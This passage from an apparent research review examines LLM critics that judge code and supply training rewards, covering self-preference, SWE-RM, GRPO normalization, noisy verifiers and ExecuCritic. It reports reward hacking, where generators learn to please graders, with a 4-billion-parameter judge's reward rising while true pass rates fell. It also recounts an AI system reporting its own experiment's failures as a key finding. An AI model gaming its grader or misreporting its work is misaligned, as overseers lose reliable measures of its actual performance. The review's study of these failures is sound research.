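The leaky suite experiment produced many wrong programs that passed weak tests. In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang asked frontier models to tell these programs from correct ones by reading them. On programs from two of the small trained models, GPT-5.6 reached an AUC of 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.89 to 0.90. A score based only on code length reached 0.63 to 0.67. GPT-5.6 had earlier reviewed some of the project's files, so DeepSeek's result is safer to rely on.

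Zhang then had two frontier models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write solutions to MBPP tasks and judge their own programs. The AUC was only 0.62 for DeepSeek and 0.64 for MiMo. The low scores could mean that the models favor their own work, but the programs changed along with the author. Frontier models rarely make plain mistakes on short exercises, so their wrong programs that pass the tests probably contain subtle errors, and another model might find them just as hard to judge.

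To check this, Zhang had each model judge the other's programs. The table gives the AUCs. Those for the other model's programs were calculated from the published differences.

| Critic | Small model's programs | DeepSeek's programs | MiMo's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Both models were far worse at judging frontier programs than the small model's programs, whichever frontier model wrote them. Each model had a higher AUC on its own programs than the other model had on the same programs, by 0.025 for DeepSeek's and 0.048 for MiMo's, but both differences could be due to chance. There is no sign that a model is worse at judging its own errors, but Zhang calls the question unresolved. If DeepSeek is better at judging code in general, as the results on the small model's programs suggest, that advantage could hide a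 handicap on its own code.

Even the AUCs of around 0.6 may overstate how well the models can spot a faulty program. 85% of DeepSeek's wrong programs and 78% of MiMo's had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so the models may mainly have recognized which tasks have weak tests. The within-task comparisons were inconclusive. GPT-5.6 also judged the frontier programs in a single session and did better than the other two models, but far worse than any of the three had done on the small model's programs.

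### Do models prefer their own work?

A critic may find faults in its own programs and still choose them over better ones. Zhang cites studies with conflicting results on whether models do this. Mahbub and Feng (2025) reduced models' preference for their own outputs by altering the outputs to obscure who wrote them. The preference returned when the researchers removed more of the differences in style, so recognizing a familiar style is probably not the whole cause. Guey and Bougault (2026) detected no such preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had validated.

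The cause is less clear. A model might favor its own work because it recognizes the style, or because it lacks the judgement to see why the human version is better. The same lack of judgement could have made its work weaker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It may have misunderstood the experiment rather than favored its own work. Adding work of similar quality from a third model would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that only lacks judgement should overrate that work too.

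Telling a model who wrote the code has had mixed effects. Zhang labeled programs as the critic's own or another model's. Truthful labels made DeepSeek relatively harsher on its own wrong programs but had no clear effect on MiMo. The DeepSeek result might also reflect differences between the two sets of programs. Zhang cites a study by Khullar and colleagues (2026) in which models were more lenient on actions that the structure of the conversation presented as their own, but stating authorship explicitly did not have this effect by itself. Removing the author's name from a program may therefore not be enough to prevent favoritism.

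### A test plan

A useful test of a critic changes one thing at a time and reports each result separately, next to the result on familiar code.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | the model that wrote the programs | the problems, and the share of tests that wrong programs pass |
| Problem difficulty | how often a fixed set of other models solves the problem | the generator, and the share of tests that wrong programs pass |
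| Nearly correct code | the share of tests that wrong programs pass | the generator and the problems |
| Presentation | comments, layout or order | what the programs do |
| Generator upgrade | the generator, with its mistakes as they come | the problems |

The upgrade test lets several things change because the team will face the same changes in practice. If the critic does much worse on it than on the generator test, nearly correct code is a likely reason. Problem difficulty ratings should come from models that are not under test, which avoids the circular labels in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. The tests that nearly correct code fails are worth checking by hand, since a faulty test can make a correct program look nearly correct.

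For each set of programs, the team should report the shares of passing and failing programs that the critic accepts, along with the within-task AUC. It should first use the threshold chosen on familiar code, then reset the threshold on a separate labeled sample of the new code and measure again. If resetting the threshold restores the result, the team needs only a small labeled sample after each upgrade. If the within-task AUC has fallen as well, the critic has become worse at telling passing programs from failing ones and probably needs retraining.

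In the presentation test, the executor should first confirm that each altered program gives the same results as before. The team can then count how many of the critic's verdicts changed from right to wrong between the two versions, and how many changed from wrong to right. Both counts are needed because accuracy could stay the same even if a tenth of the verdicts changed in each direction. The critic's instructions should stay the same throughout, because *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that verdicts on code also depend on prompt wording and task format.

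To test for self-preference, several models should judge the same programs, including ones they wrote. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) used this design with 1,221 Java and 1,091 Python functions. A model's low score at judging its own programs is evidence that authorship is the problem only if other models of similar ability judge those programs better.

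The number of problems matters more than the number of programs. If a critic is right about 85% of the time and judges one list per problem, measuring the difference between two separate sets of problems to within 3 points takes about 1,100 problems in each set. With 137 in each, the margin is about 8.5 points, wide enough to hide the whole effect of stronger generators in *Aletheia*. Using the same problems in both conditions usually narrows the margin. So does writing several lists per problem, though extra lists help less than new problems would.

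## Using a critic's score to train the generator

A generator changes with every training update, so a critic that supplies its reward is always judging slightly unfamiliar code. The critic's mistakes also affect what the generator writes next. Researchers accept these risks because a critic's scores can still provide a training signal when every program in a group fails its tests.

### Equal at selection, unequal as rewards

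Shum and colleagues trained critics to read a coding agent's whole run on a repository task, including the final patch, and answer yes or no to whether the agent had solved the problem. The score is the critic's probability of "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Shum and colleagues found that two of their early critics improved best-of-N selection almost equally, so they tried each as the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator trained with critic A improved steadily, but training with critic B became unstable and then collapsed.

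| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-N selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| ECE | a third of B's | – |
| Agent runs used for training | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passing to failing runs | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of the runs | several generators and task sets | one outside generator, one task set |
| Result as a reward | steady improvement | collapse |

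This is a good reason not to choose a reward critic by its best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on the top-ranked program. But B was worse than A at both ranking and calibration, so we can't tell from this comparison which weakness caused the collapse. The AUC gap is also hard to interpret because Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all tasks together, while reinforcement learning compares only programs for the same task.

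### The recipe for SWE-RM

The final critic, SWE-RM, is a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 agent runs and kept about 100,000. They dropped tasks that no run had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair.

The amount of training data mattered more for calibration than for selection. With fewer than 5,000 runs to train on, best-of-N accuracy could fall as N grew, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong program with a high score. Beyond 25,000 runs, selection improved little, but the scores of passing and failing runs kept moving further apart. A critic trained on 500 runs had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

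Shum and colleagues then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of passing to failing runs. The table shows how the critics performed on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The second column can be calculated from the ratio.

| Passing to failing | Share of training runs that pass | AUC | ECE | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
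| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

They chose 2:1, which had the best AUC and ECE. The ratio had little effect on AUC or selection, but the worst ECE was more than four times the best, probably because a critic trained mostly on failing code gives scores that are too low. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved about 67% of these tasks. If the critic trained on data with an 11% pass rate gave scores averaging 11%, they would be 56 points too low on average, close to its measured ECE of 0.541. The match is looser for the other ratios, but much of the miscalibration seems to come from scores being too low overall, which need not change their order.

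Training the critic on runs from more than one generator improved its ranking. With runs from both Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, AUC was 0.804 on one Qwen generator and 0.751 on another. It was 0.785 and 0.727 with runs from the tested generator alone, and 0.778 and 0.728 with runs from Claude alone.

The critic also needs a context window long enough to read the whole run. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% at 128,000. SWE-RM accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

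### Adding the score to the test result

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the outcome of the run.

| Outcome | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finishes, but the patch fails | 0 + score | 0 to 1 |
| The agent does not finish | −0.5 + score | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A failing patch can never receive a higher reward than a passing one, whatever score the critic gives it. The critic's score determines the order among passing patches and among failing ones.

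The generator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, made 16 attempts at each task. It was trained with GSPO, which is related to GRPO and calculates advantages in the same way. With the combined reward, the generator solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. The combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
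|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated critic only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Taken alone, the 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could be chance, since it is 15 tasks out of 500. Gains of 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks make it more believable, although all the scores come from the same trained models. Some of the gain may also come from the penalty for unfinished runs, which the test reward seems to lack, since Shum and colleagues describe it as a plain 0 or 1.

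SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on these four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it produced faster progress at first but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores.

The poorly calibrated critic did 8.4 to 16.3 points worse than SWE-RM alone. Shum and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration matters in reinforcement learning. But this critic also had a lower AUC, and it had trained on only 5,000 runs, all from one generator and one set of tasks. To isolate calibration, researchers could train one generator on SWE-RM's scores and another on the same scores distorted without changing their order.

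### Which miscalibration matters

If the critic's scores are the only reward, GRPO's group normalization, which turns rewards into advantages, removes some kinds of miscalibration completely. Suppose each score s becomes a + b × s, where b is positive. The average becomes a + b × mean and the standard deviation is multiplied by b, so the advantage is

A = (a + b × s − a − b × mean) / (b × standard deviation) = (s − mean) / standard deviation

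A critic that overrates every program by 0.2 therefore trains the generator exactly as well as the same critic without that error. The ranking critic from the section on measurement, which gave every passing program 0.9 and every failing one 0.8, would produce the same advantages as the executor, even though its ECE is 0.35.

Shum and colleagues argue that a perfectly calibrated score gives the same average update as the true test results, even without group normalization. The base-rate critic is a counterexample. It gave every program 0.5, which was perfectly calibrated but could provide no training signal.

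Group normalization can cancel a correction to the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a correction for a checker with known error rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The correction shifts and rescales a pass/fail reward. They point out that it would have no effect before group normalization, so they apply it afterwards.

Errors that differ between programs for the same task don't cancel. In the earlier table of ten programs, the original critic gave task A's four passing programs 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and it gave the failing one 0.8. If these scores are the only reward, the failing program gets an advantage of +0.29, and two of the passing programs get −1.18. The generator would learn to write more programs like the failing one, even though the critic's average error on this task is small.

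When we add the critic's scores to test results, shifting every score by the same constant still leaves the advantages unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes them. The next table shows the advantages of four programs when the reward is the test result plus a weight times the critic's score.

| Test result | Critic's score | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
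| pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.06 | +1.36 | +1.40 |
| pass | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.94 | +0.40 | −0.23 |
| fail | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.40 | +0.23 |
| fail | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.06 | −1.36 | −1.40 |

With a weight of 3 on the critic's score, training favors a failing program over a passing one. At the same weight, a critic whose scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 has much less influence than one that ranks the programs identically but uses the whole range. Miscalibration does matter here, because it changes how much the critic affects training.

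Lowering the weight on the critic's score does not help in groups where every program gets the same test result, because normalization then cancels the weight. Suppose all eight programs in a group fail, and the critic gives seven of them 0.10 and the other 0.12. Whether the weight is 1 or 0.01, the program with 0.12 gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as if it were the only one to pass. A meaningless difference of 0.02 can therefore have as much effect as a real success, and the test results in these groups can't offset it. A team could avoid this by skipping groups where the scores are very close, or by not dividing by the standard deviation in groups where all the programs fail.

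### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error GRPO can tolerate when a checker returns pass or fail. Their answer depends on J, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On average, a correct program earns a reward equal to the true positive rate and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference is J, and GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ:

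average advantage of correct programs − average advantage of wrong programs = J / σ

If p is the share of the generator's programs that are wrong, the simplest version of their model gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η depends on the size of the training steps. When J is positive, p shrinks and the generator improves. When J is zero, the generator drifts in no particular direction, and when J is negative, it gets worse. The model predicts that errors slow learning but do not change the end result, provided that J stays positive.

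A critic's errors slow learning most on hard tasks. Suppose a critic accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. If half the programs are wrong, J/σ is about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a perfect checker. If 90% are wrong, J/σ is about 1.05, compared with 3.33 for a perfect checker, so learning is less than a third as fast as it would be with the perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by flipping correct test results at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is an average over five runs.

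| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory, and the fall at J = −0.1 is large. Rad and colleagues suspect that the fall was partly a side effect, since a failing model may write longer answers that hit the length limit and count as failures. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the scores still far apart, so the table does not confirm that noisy training eventually reaches the same scores as clean training.

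The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula explains why, at least early in training, when 87% of programs are wrong. J/σ is then 1.56 for the checker that rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong ones. On easy tasks, where most programs are correct, the second checker has the higher J/σ. A critic for hard tasks should therefore probably be strict, if its errors are close to random.

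Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises and reversed all the test results for some groups of programs, choosing each group with a fixed probability. The scores are the average share of unit tests that the generator's programs pass on 90 validation problems late in training. J is 1 minus twice the share of reversed groups.

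| Groups with reversed results | J | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

At J = 0.7, Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of the improvement that clean rewards gave, while Plesner and colleagues' generator lost almost none. Training time may explain the difference, because Plesner and colleagues trained their generator on each problem about 33 times, with newly drawn errors each time, so the errors could average out. This fits the prediction that noise mainly slows learning.

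The sweep has three to six runs for each noise rate, although some of the paper's other comparisons have only one. At 15% noise, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.7. The low starting point may also make the results look more impressive than they are. Qwen3 8B scored only 0.487 before training, less than its developers report, and early answers often ran out of space before they included any code. The noise never reversed the penalty for missing code, so the generator could learn to finish its answers at any noise rate. Plesner and colleagues say they can't fully separate that improvement from better programming.

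Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error. The good and bad programs swap places together, so on average the update keeps its direction as long as fewer than half the groups are reversed. A critic is more likely to misjudge only some of the programs in a group. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of individual programs, the best score fell from 0.901 to 0.864. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Each of these settings had two runs.

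Real critics did worse than random errors would suggest. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the executor with a language model judge that read each program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even though the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of true passes, but the smaller one accepted more failures. They did only one training run with each judge.

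Cai and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. When a 1.5-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward, training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 12.6% to 8.7%. Training with a rule-based checker instead raised it from 12.6% to 15.9%. Three other generators improved with the judge, but less than with the checker.

Training can lower a model's score even when J is positive. In another of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted 20% of incorrect answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on how the model had formatted them. J was therefore 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. The average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with training, although the theory predicted an improvement. The theory assumes that errors are random, but this checker always gave the same verdict to identical answers to the same problem. With either of Cai and colleagues'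 corrections, the score rose above 31%. Persistent errors in a test suite can do similar damage.

As with AUC, a team should measure J within each task. At a threshold of 0.5, the original critic in our ten-program table has an overall J of 0.6. But it accepts every attempt at task A and rejects every attempt at task B, so J is zero within each task and the generator would learn nothing from the critic's verdicts. The team should also remeasure J as the generator changes.

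### When an added reward changes what is best

Reward shaping means adding a second signal to the main reward to guide learning. The danger is that the generator may learn to maximize the added signal at the expense of the original goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of addition is always safe. It has the form

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

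Here Φ, called the potential, can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The best strategy under the original reward is still the best after the addition. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition of another form makes a worse strategy look best in some tasks.

We can use a critic's estimate of success as the potential. Suppose an agent is repairing `open_safe`, and the critic gives the original code a 20% chance of passing. The agent adds a needless check for two dots, which lowers the estimate to 10%, then switches to `commonpath`, which raises it to 80%. With γ = 1, the two edits receive rewards of −0.1 and +0.7. The potential has to return to zero when the run ends, which adds a reward of −0.8. The three rewards add up to −0.2, the negative of the starting estimate. Every attempt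 starts from the same code and gets the same total from the critic, so which attempt earns the most reward depends only on the test results.

The agent still learns from the rewards which edit helped. If we rewarded it for every rise in the estimate but didn't penalize falls, it could collect a reward of 0.7 repeatedly by breaking the function and repairing it. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that don't have the safe form.

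The guarantee is of little use for plain GRPO, which gives each program a single total reward. A safe addition is the same for every program in the group, so it cancels out and has no effect. If a team wants the critic to affect plain GRPO, it has to accept an addition that could change what is best. Using the safe form requires a training method that rewards individual steps.

SWE-RM's score is an addition of the unsafe kind. A passing patch always gets at least as much reward as a failing one, but an agent has to choose an approach before it knows whether the patch will pass. Suppose one approach passes 80% of the time and gets an average score of 0.5 from the critic, while another passes 60% of the time and gets 0.9. The combined reward averages 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for the first and 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for the second, so the approach that fails more often gets more reward. The first would get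 more if the critic's score were given any weight below 0.5.

Developers may intend the critic's score to change which behavior is optimal. If the critic detects faults that the tests miss, its score may be closer than the test result to what people want. The shaping theorem can't establish whether it is, because it assumes the original reward is correct.

### Learning to please the grader

A generator trained on a critic's scores could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. This generator behaves just like one that tries to write good code, except where the critic is wrong, so an ordinary evaluation can't distinguish the two.

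*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a model that learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an agent in a game for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) tests whether a language model is trying to please its grader by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader prefers. The researchers train the model further on artificial documents that state as fact that the grader prefers one thing and that users or developers prefer the opposite. They then count how often the model takes each side. The documents include both preferences because the grader's alone would leave the result ambiguous. For example, if the documents said only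 that the grader prefers Python list comprehensions to for-loops, and the model started to write list comprehensions, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users prefer them too.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The results may not apply to models that have also had safety training.

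The finding applies to all graders, including executors. A generator trained against an executor might write code that recognizes the tests. But a critic probably gives the generator more ways to raise its score without improving the code, because a critic also reads comments, variable names and explanations, which have no effect on the test result. Teams should watch for the pattern seen in the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, where the reward rose while the true pass rate fell, though nobody established why that generator declined.

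To notice this in time, the team has to keep running the executor on some of the generator's programs, using tests that play no part in the reward. If the critic's scores and these test results diverge, the team can lower the critic's weight or stop training. Cao and He build a similar safeguard into training by making the critic's weight depend on how closely its scores match the executor's results.

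## Training the critic and generator together

A generator's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed critic can gradually get worse at detecting them. Joint training also updates the critic, using the programs the generator is currently writing.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in agents that shop online, do household chores in a text game, run simulated science experiments and search for information. Early in training, the agents make coarse mistakes, and general advice helps. Later mistakes are subtle and hard to locate, so the same advice becomes redundant or misleading. Li and colleagues report that a frozen critic's advice helped less and less as the agent improved. With joint training, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 77.9% across the four environments, compared with 70.6% for GRPO alone. But the GRPO runs had no critic, so this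 gap doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping the critic up to date.

### One training step in ExecuCritic

ExecuCritic (September 2026) applies joint training to code. Cao and He build the generator and the critic on the same frozen language model, usually Qwen3-8B. Each gets its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and training changes only the adapters. The two models therefore share most of their coding ability, but updating the critic doesn't change how the generator writes code.

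Both models first get some supervised training. The critic trains on a few thousand programs, each with its test results and either a stronger model's critique or the type of failure. Each step of joint training then goes as follows.

1. The generator writes eight programs for a task.
2. The executor runs them on the task's hidden tests. It returns pass or fail for each, and the type of failure from the error trace.
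3. The critic reads each program, writes a short critique and then gives its verdict. The probability it puts on "pass" is the program's score.
4. The method calculates an advantage for each program from the test results and the critic's scores.
5. The critic trains on the test results.
6. The generator trains on the advantages from step 4.

The order matters because the scores in step 4 come from a critic not yet trained on these test results. If the critic scored the programs again after step 5, its scores would match the executor's results partly because it had just trained on them.

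The critic's loss, which training tries to reduce, has three parts:

critic loss = verdict loss + 0.5 × ranking loss + 0.2 × diagnosis loss

Suppose two of the eight programs pass, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The six failing programs have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

The verdict loss is −ln(probability the critic gave to the actual result). It is 0.51 for the passing program, which the critic scored 0.6, and 1.20 for the failing program, which the critic wrongly scored 0.7.

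The ranking loss compares every passing program with every failing one and penalizes any pair in which the passing program doesn't score at least 0.2 higher. Only one of the twelve pairs is penalized. Its passing program scores 0.6 and its failing program scores 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.3.

The diagnosis loss applies only to failing programs. It trains the critic to name the failure type shown in the executor's trace. A critique can name the correct type even if it identifies the wrong line as the cause. Unlike CTRL's reward, this loss does not depend on whether the critic's advice leads to a successful repair.

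### A worked group

ExecuCritic calculates the generator's advantage as

new advantage = A + α × ρ × S

A is the ordinary GRPO advantage. S is the critic's score for the program, standardized within the group in the same way. The rank correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the critic's scores agree with the test results within the group. The constant α is 0.5.

To find ρ, we rank the eight programs by score and by test result, with tied programs sharing their average rank, and correlate the two sets of ranks. The passing programs rank first and third by score, so ρ is 0.63. The scores average 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

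| Test result | Critic's score | A | S | α × ρ × S | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.81 | +0.57 | +2.30 |
| pass | 0.6 | +1.73 | +0.65 | +0.21 | +1.94 |
| fail | 0.7 | −0.58 | +1.04 | +0.33 | −0.25 |
| fail | 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.62 |
| fail | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −0.74 |
| fail | 0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.80 |
| fail | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.89 | −0.28 | −0.86 |
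| fail | 0.1 | −0.58 | −1.28 | −0.40 | −0.98 |

GRPO alone would discourage all six failing programs equally. With the critic's scores, training discourages the lowest-scoring of the six about four times as strongly as the highest-scoring.

With α at 0.5 and eight programs, a failing program can't have a higher advantage than a passing one, because their ordinary advantages always differ by at least 2 and the critic can reduce that difference by at most 2. But a failing program can still have a positive advantage. Suppose only one program passes, with a score of 0.9, while a failing program scores 0.85 and the other six score between 0.10 and 0.20. The failing program's advantage rises from −0.38 to about +0.10, so the generator learns to write more programs like it. This may help if the program is nearly right.

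### What the weight measures

Cao and He call the result a "calibrated advantage", but the weight ρ measures only how well the critic ranks. If the critic halved all its scores, ρ, S and therefore every advantage would stay the same. The verdict loss encourages calibration, but the advantage formula doesn't measure whether the critic is calibrated.

When all eight programs fail, the test results don't rank them, so the correlation between those results and the critic's scores is undefined. The natural choice is to set it to zero. The ordinary advantage is also zero, so the generator learns nothing from the group. Setting the correlation to zero avoids rewarding meaningless differences between scores, but unlike SWE-RM's reward, it gives no signal on tasks the generator can't yet solve.

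The critic has less influence when few programs pass. Test results take only two values, so if the critic gives eight programs eight different scores, ρ stays below 1 even when every passing program ranks above every failing one. The highest possible ρ is 0.87 when four of the eight pass, 0.76 when two pass and 0.58 when one passes.

A negative ρ reverses the critic's scores, so the programs it rated lowest get a bonus. That would make sense if the critic consistently rated failing programs above passing ones, but in a group of eight a negative ρ often arises by chance. If a critic's scores are unrelated to the test results, ρ averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√7 = 0.38. With two passing programs, such a critic would reach our example's 0.63 in one group out of fourteen. Averaging ρ over many recent groups would show more reliably how far to trust the critic.

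An uninformative critic does little harm on average. A negative ρ reverses its scores, so its contribution always agrees with the test results on balance. It adds an average of about 7% to the ordinary advantage, plus some noise.

A critic that can tell passing programs from failing ones but ranks the failing ones badly is a greater concern. If we swapped the 0.7 and 0.1 scores of two failing programs, ρ would still be 0.63, but their advantages of −0.25 and −0.98 would also swap. The critic's agreement with pass/fail results determines the weight given to its ranking of the failing programs, but those results can't check that ranking. For example, a critic might correctly learn that programs using `commonpath` usually pass, and then rank the others by how tidy they look. Researchers could test the ranking with information the formula doesn't use, either by counting how many individual tests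 each failing program passes or by having the generator try to repair each one several times.

### How much of the gain comes from training

The table gives the average pass rate on six programming benchmarks and the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository tasks.

| Version | Six benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| ExecuCritic | 48.3% | 18.3% |
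| Critic's score left out of the advantage (α = 0) | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Constant weight (ρ = 1) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the generator | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| No ranking loss | 46.3% | 16.1% |
| No diagnosis loss | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| No shared base model | 46.9% | 16.7% |
| One refinement round instead of three | 46.9% | 16.8% |

The overall gain is probably real, because it held when Cao and He repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. The gains on five benchmarks were 3.2 to 3.7 points, with every confidence interval above zero. ExecuCritic also took only about 240 of the 400 training steps to match the final accuracy of GRPO without a critic, although each of its steps includes extra work for the critic. Compared with GRPO alone, it reduced errors from wrong imports or library calls by 34% and deep logic errors by 17%, so the critic seems to help most with mistakes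 that have a distinctive trace.

Replacing the weight with a constant lowers performance by 2.3 points, which suggests the weight is valuable. But the drop may have other causes, because the constant also increases the critic's influence in almost every group and may let the critic train the generator in groups where every program fails. A fairer test would use a smaller constant, equal to the average ρ, and skip those groups. Even with the constant weight, the system did better than when Cao and He left the critic's score out.

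ExecuCritic also uses the critic after training. The generator writes eight programs, the critic ranks them, and the executor runs the top three. If none passes, the generator gets the critique of the highest-scoring failure and writes eight more, for up to three rounds. Limiting the loop to one round removes 1.4 of the 3.4 points gained over GRPO. Even then, the critic still chooses from eight programs, so measuring how much the generator itself improved would require the pass rate when each system submits a single program without the critic's help.

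The paper is unclear on this point. Cao and He say they used greedy decoding on the short programming benchmarks, which normally means one program per task. If they generated only one, the number of refinement rounds could not have changed the result.

It also matters which tests run inside the loop, because Cao and He define the executor as running the hidden tests. If the loop uses the hidden tests that decide the final score, the system gets several graded attempts and can stop as soon as one succeeds. The score would then overstate what the system can do for users, who wouldn't have those tests. The comparison is much fairer if the loop uses only example tests from the task description. The loop may well have used weaker tests, because a baseline that ran every sampled program improved only from 40.9% with two executions to 45.4% with 24, which is a small rise for 24 graded attempts.

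With the same number of executions, ExecuCritic keeps a lead.

| Executions per task | GRPO without a critic | ExecuCritic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.2% | 45.8% |
| 8 | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| 24 | 45.0% | 48.7% |

The 2.6-point lead with two executions suggests that repeated refinement does not explain the whole advantage. Some of that lead may still come from the critic's choice of which two programs to run.

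### An AUC and a rank correlation that disagree

Cao and He compared their critic with three others on programs from a validation set. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated using the formula below.

| Critic | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Failure type F1 | Reported Spearman | Highest Spearman for this AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.604 | 0.382 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
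| Trained to rerank programs | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Number-only scorer | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.689 | – | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| ExecuCritic | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

ExecuCritic's critic is the best on every measure, but the AUC and Spearman columns don't fit together. Spearman is a rank correlation like ρ, here between the critic's scores and the test results. For pass/fail results in a large pool of programs with no tied scores, AUC determines it exactly:

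Spearman = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of programs that pass. The square root is largest when half the programs pass, at 0.866. An AUC of 0.728 therefore allows a Spearman correlation of at most 0.456 × 0.866 = 0.39, and if only a fifth of the programs passed, the correlation would be 0.32. Tied scores can raise the limit, but even a critic that used just two different scores could not exceed 0.68. All four critics are above the limit for untied scores. Working backwards, a Spearman of 0.71 requires an AUC of at least 0.91.

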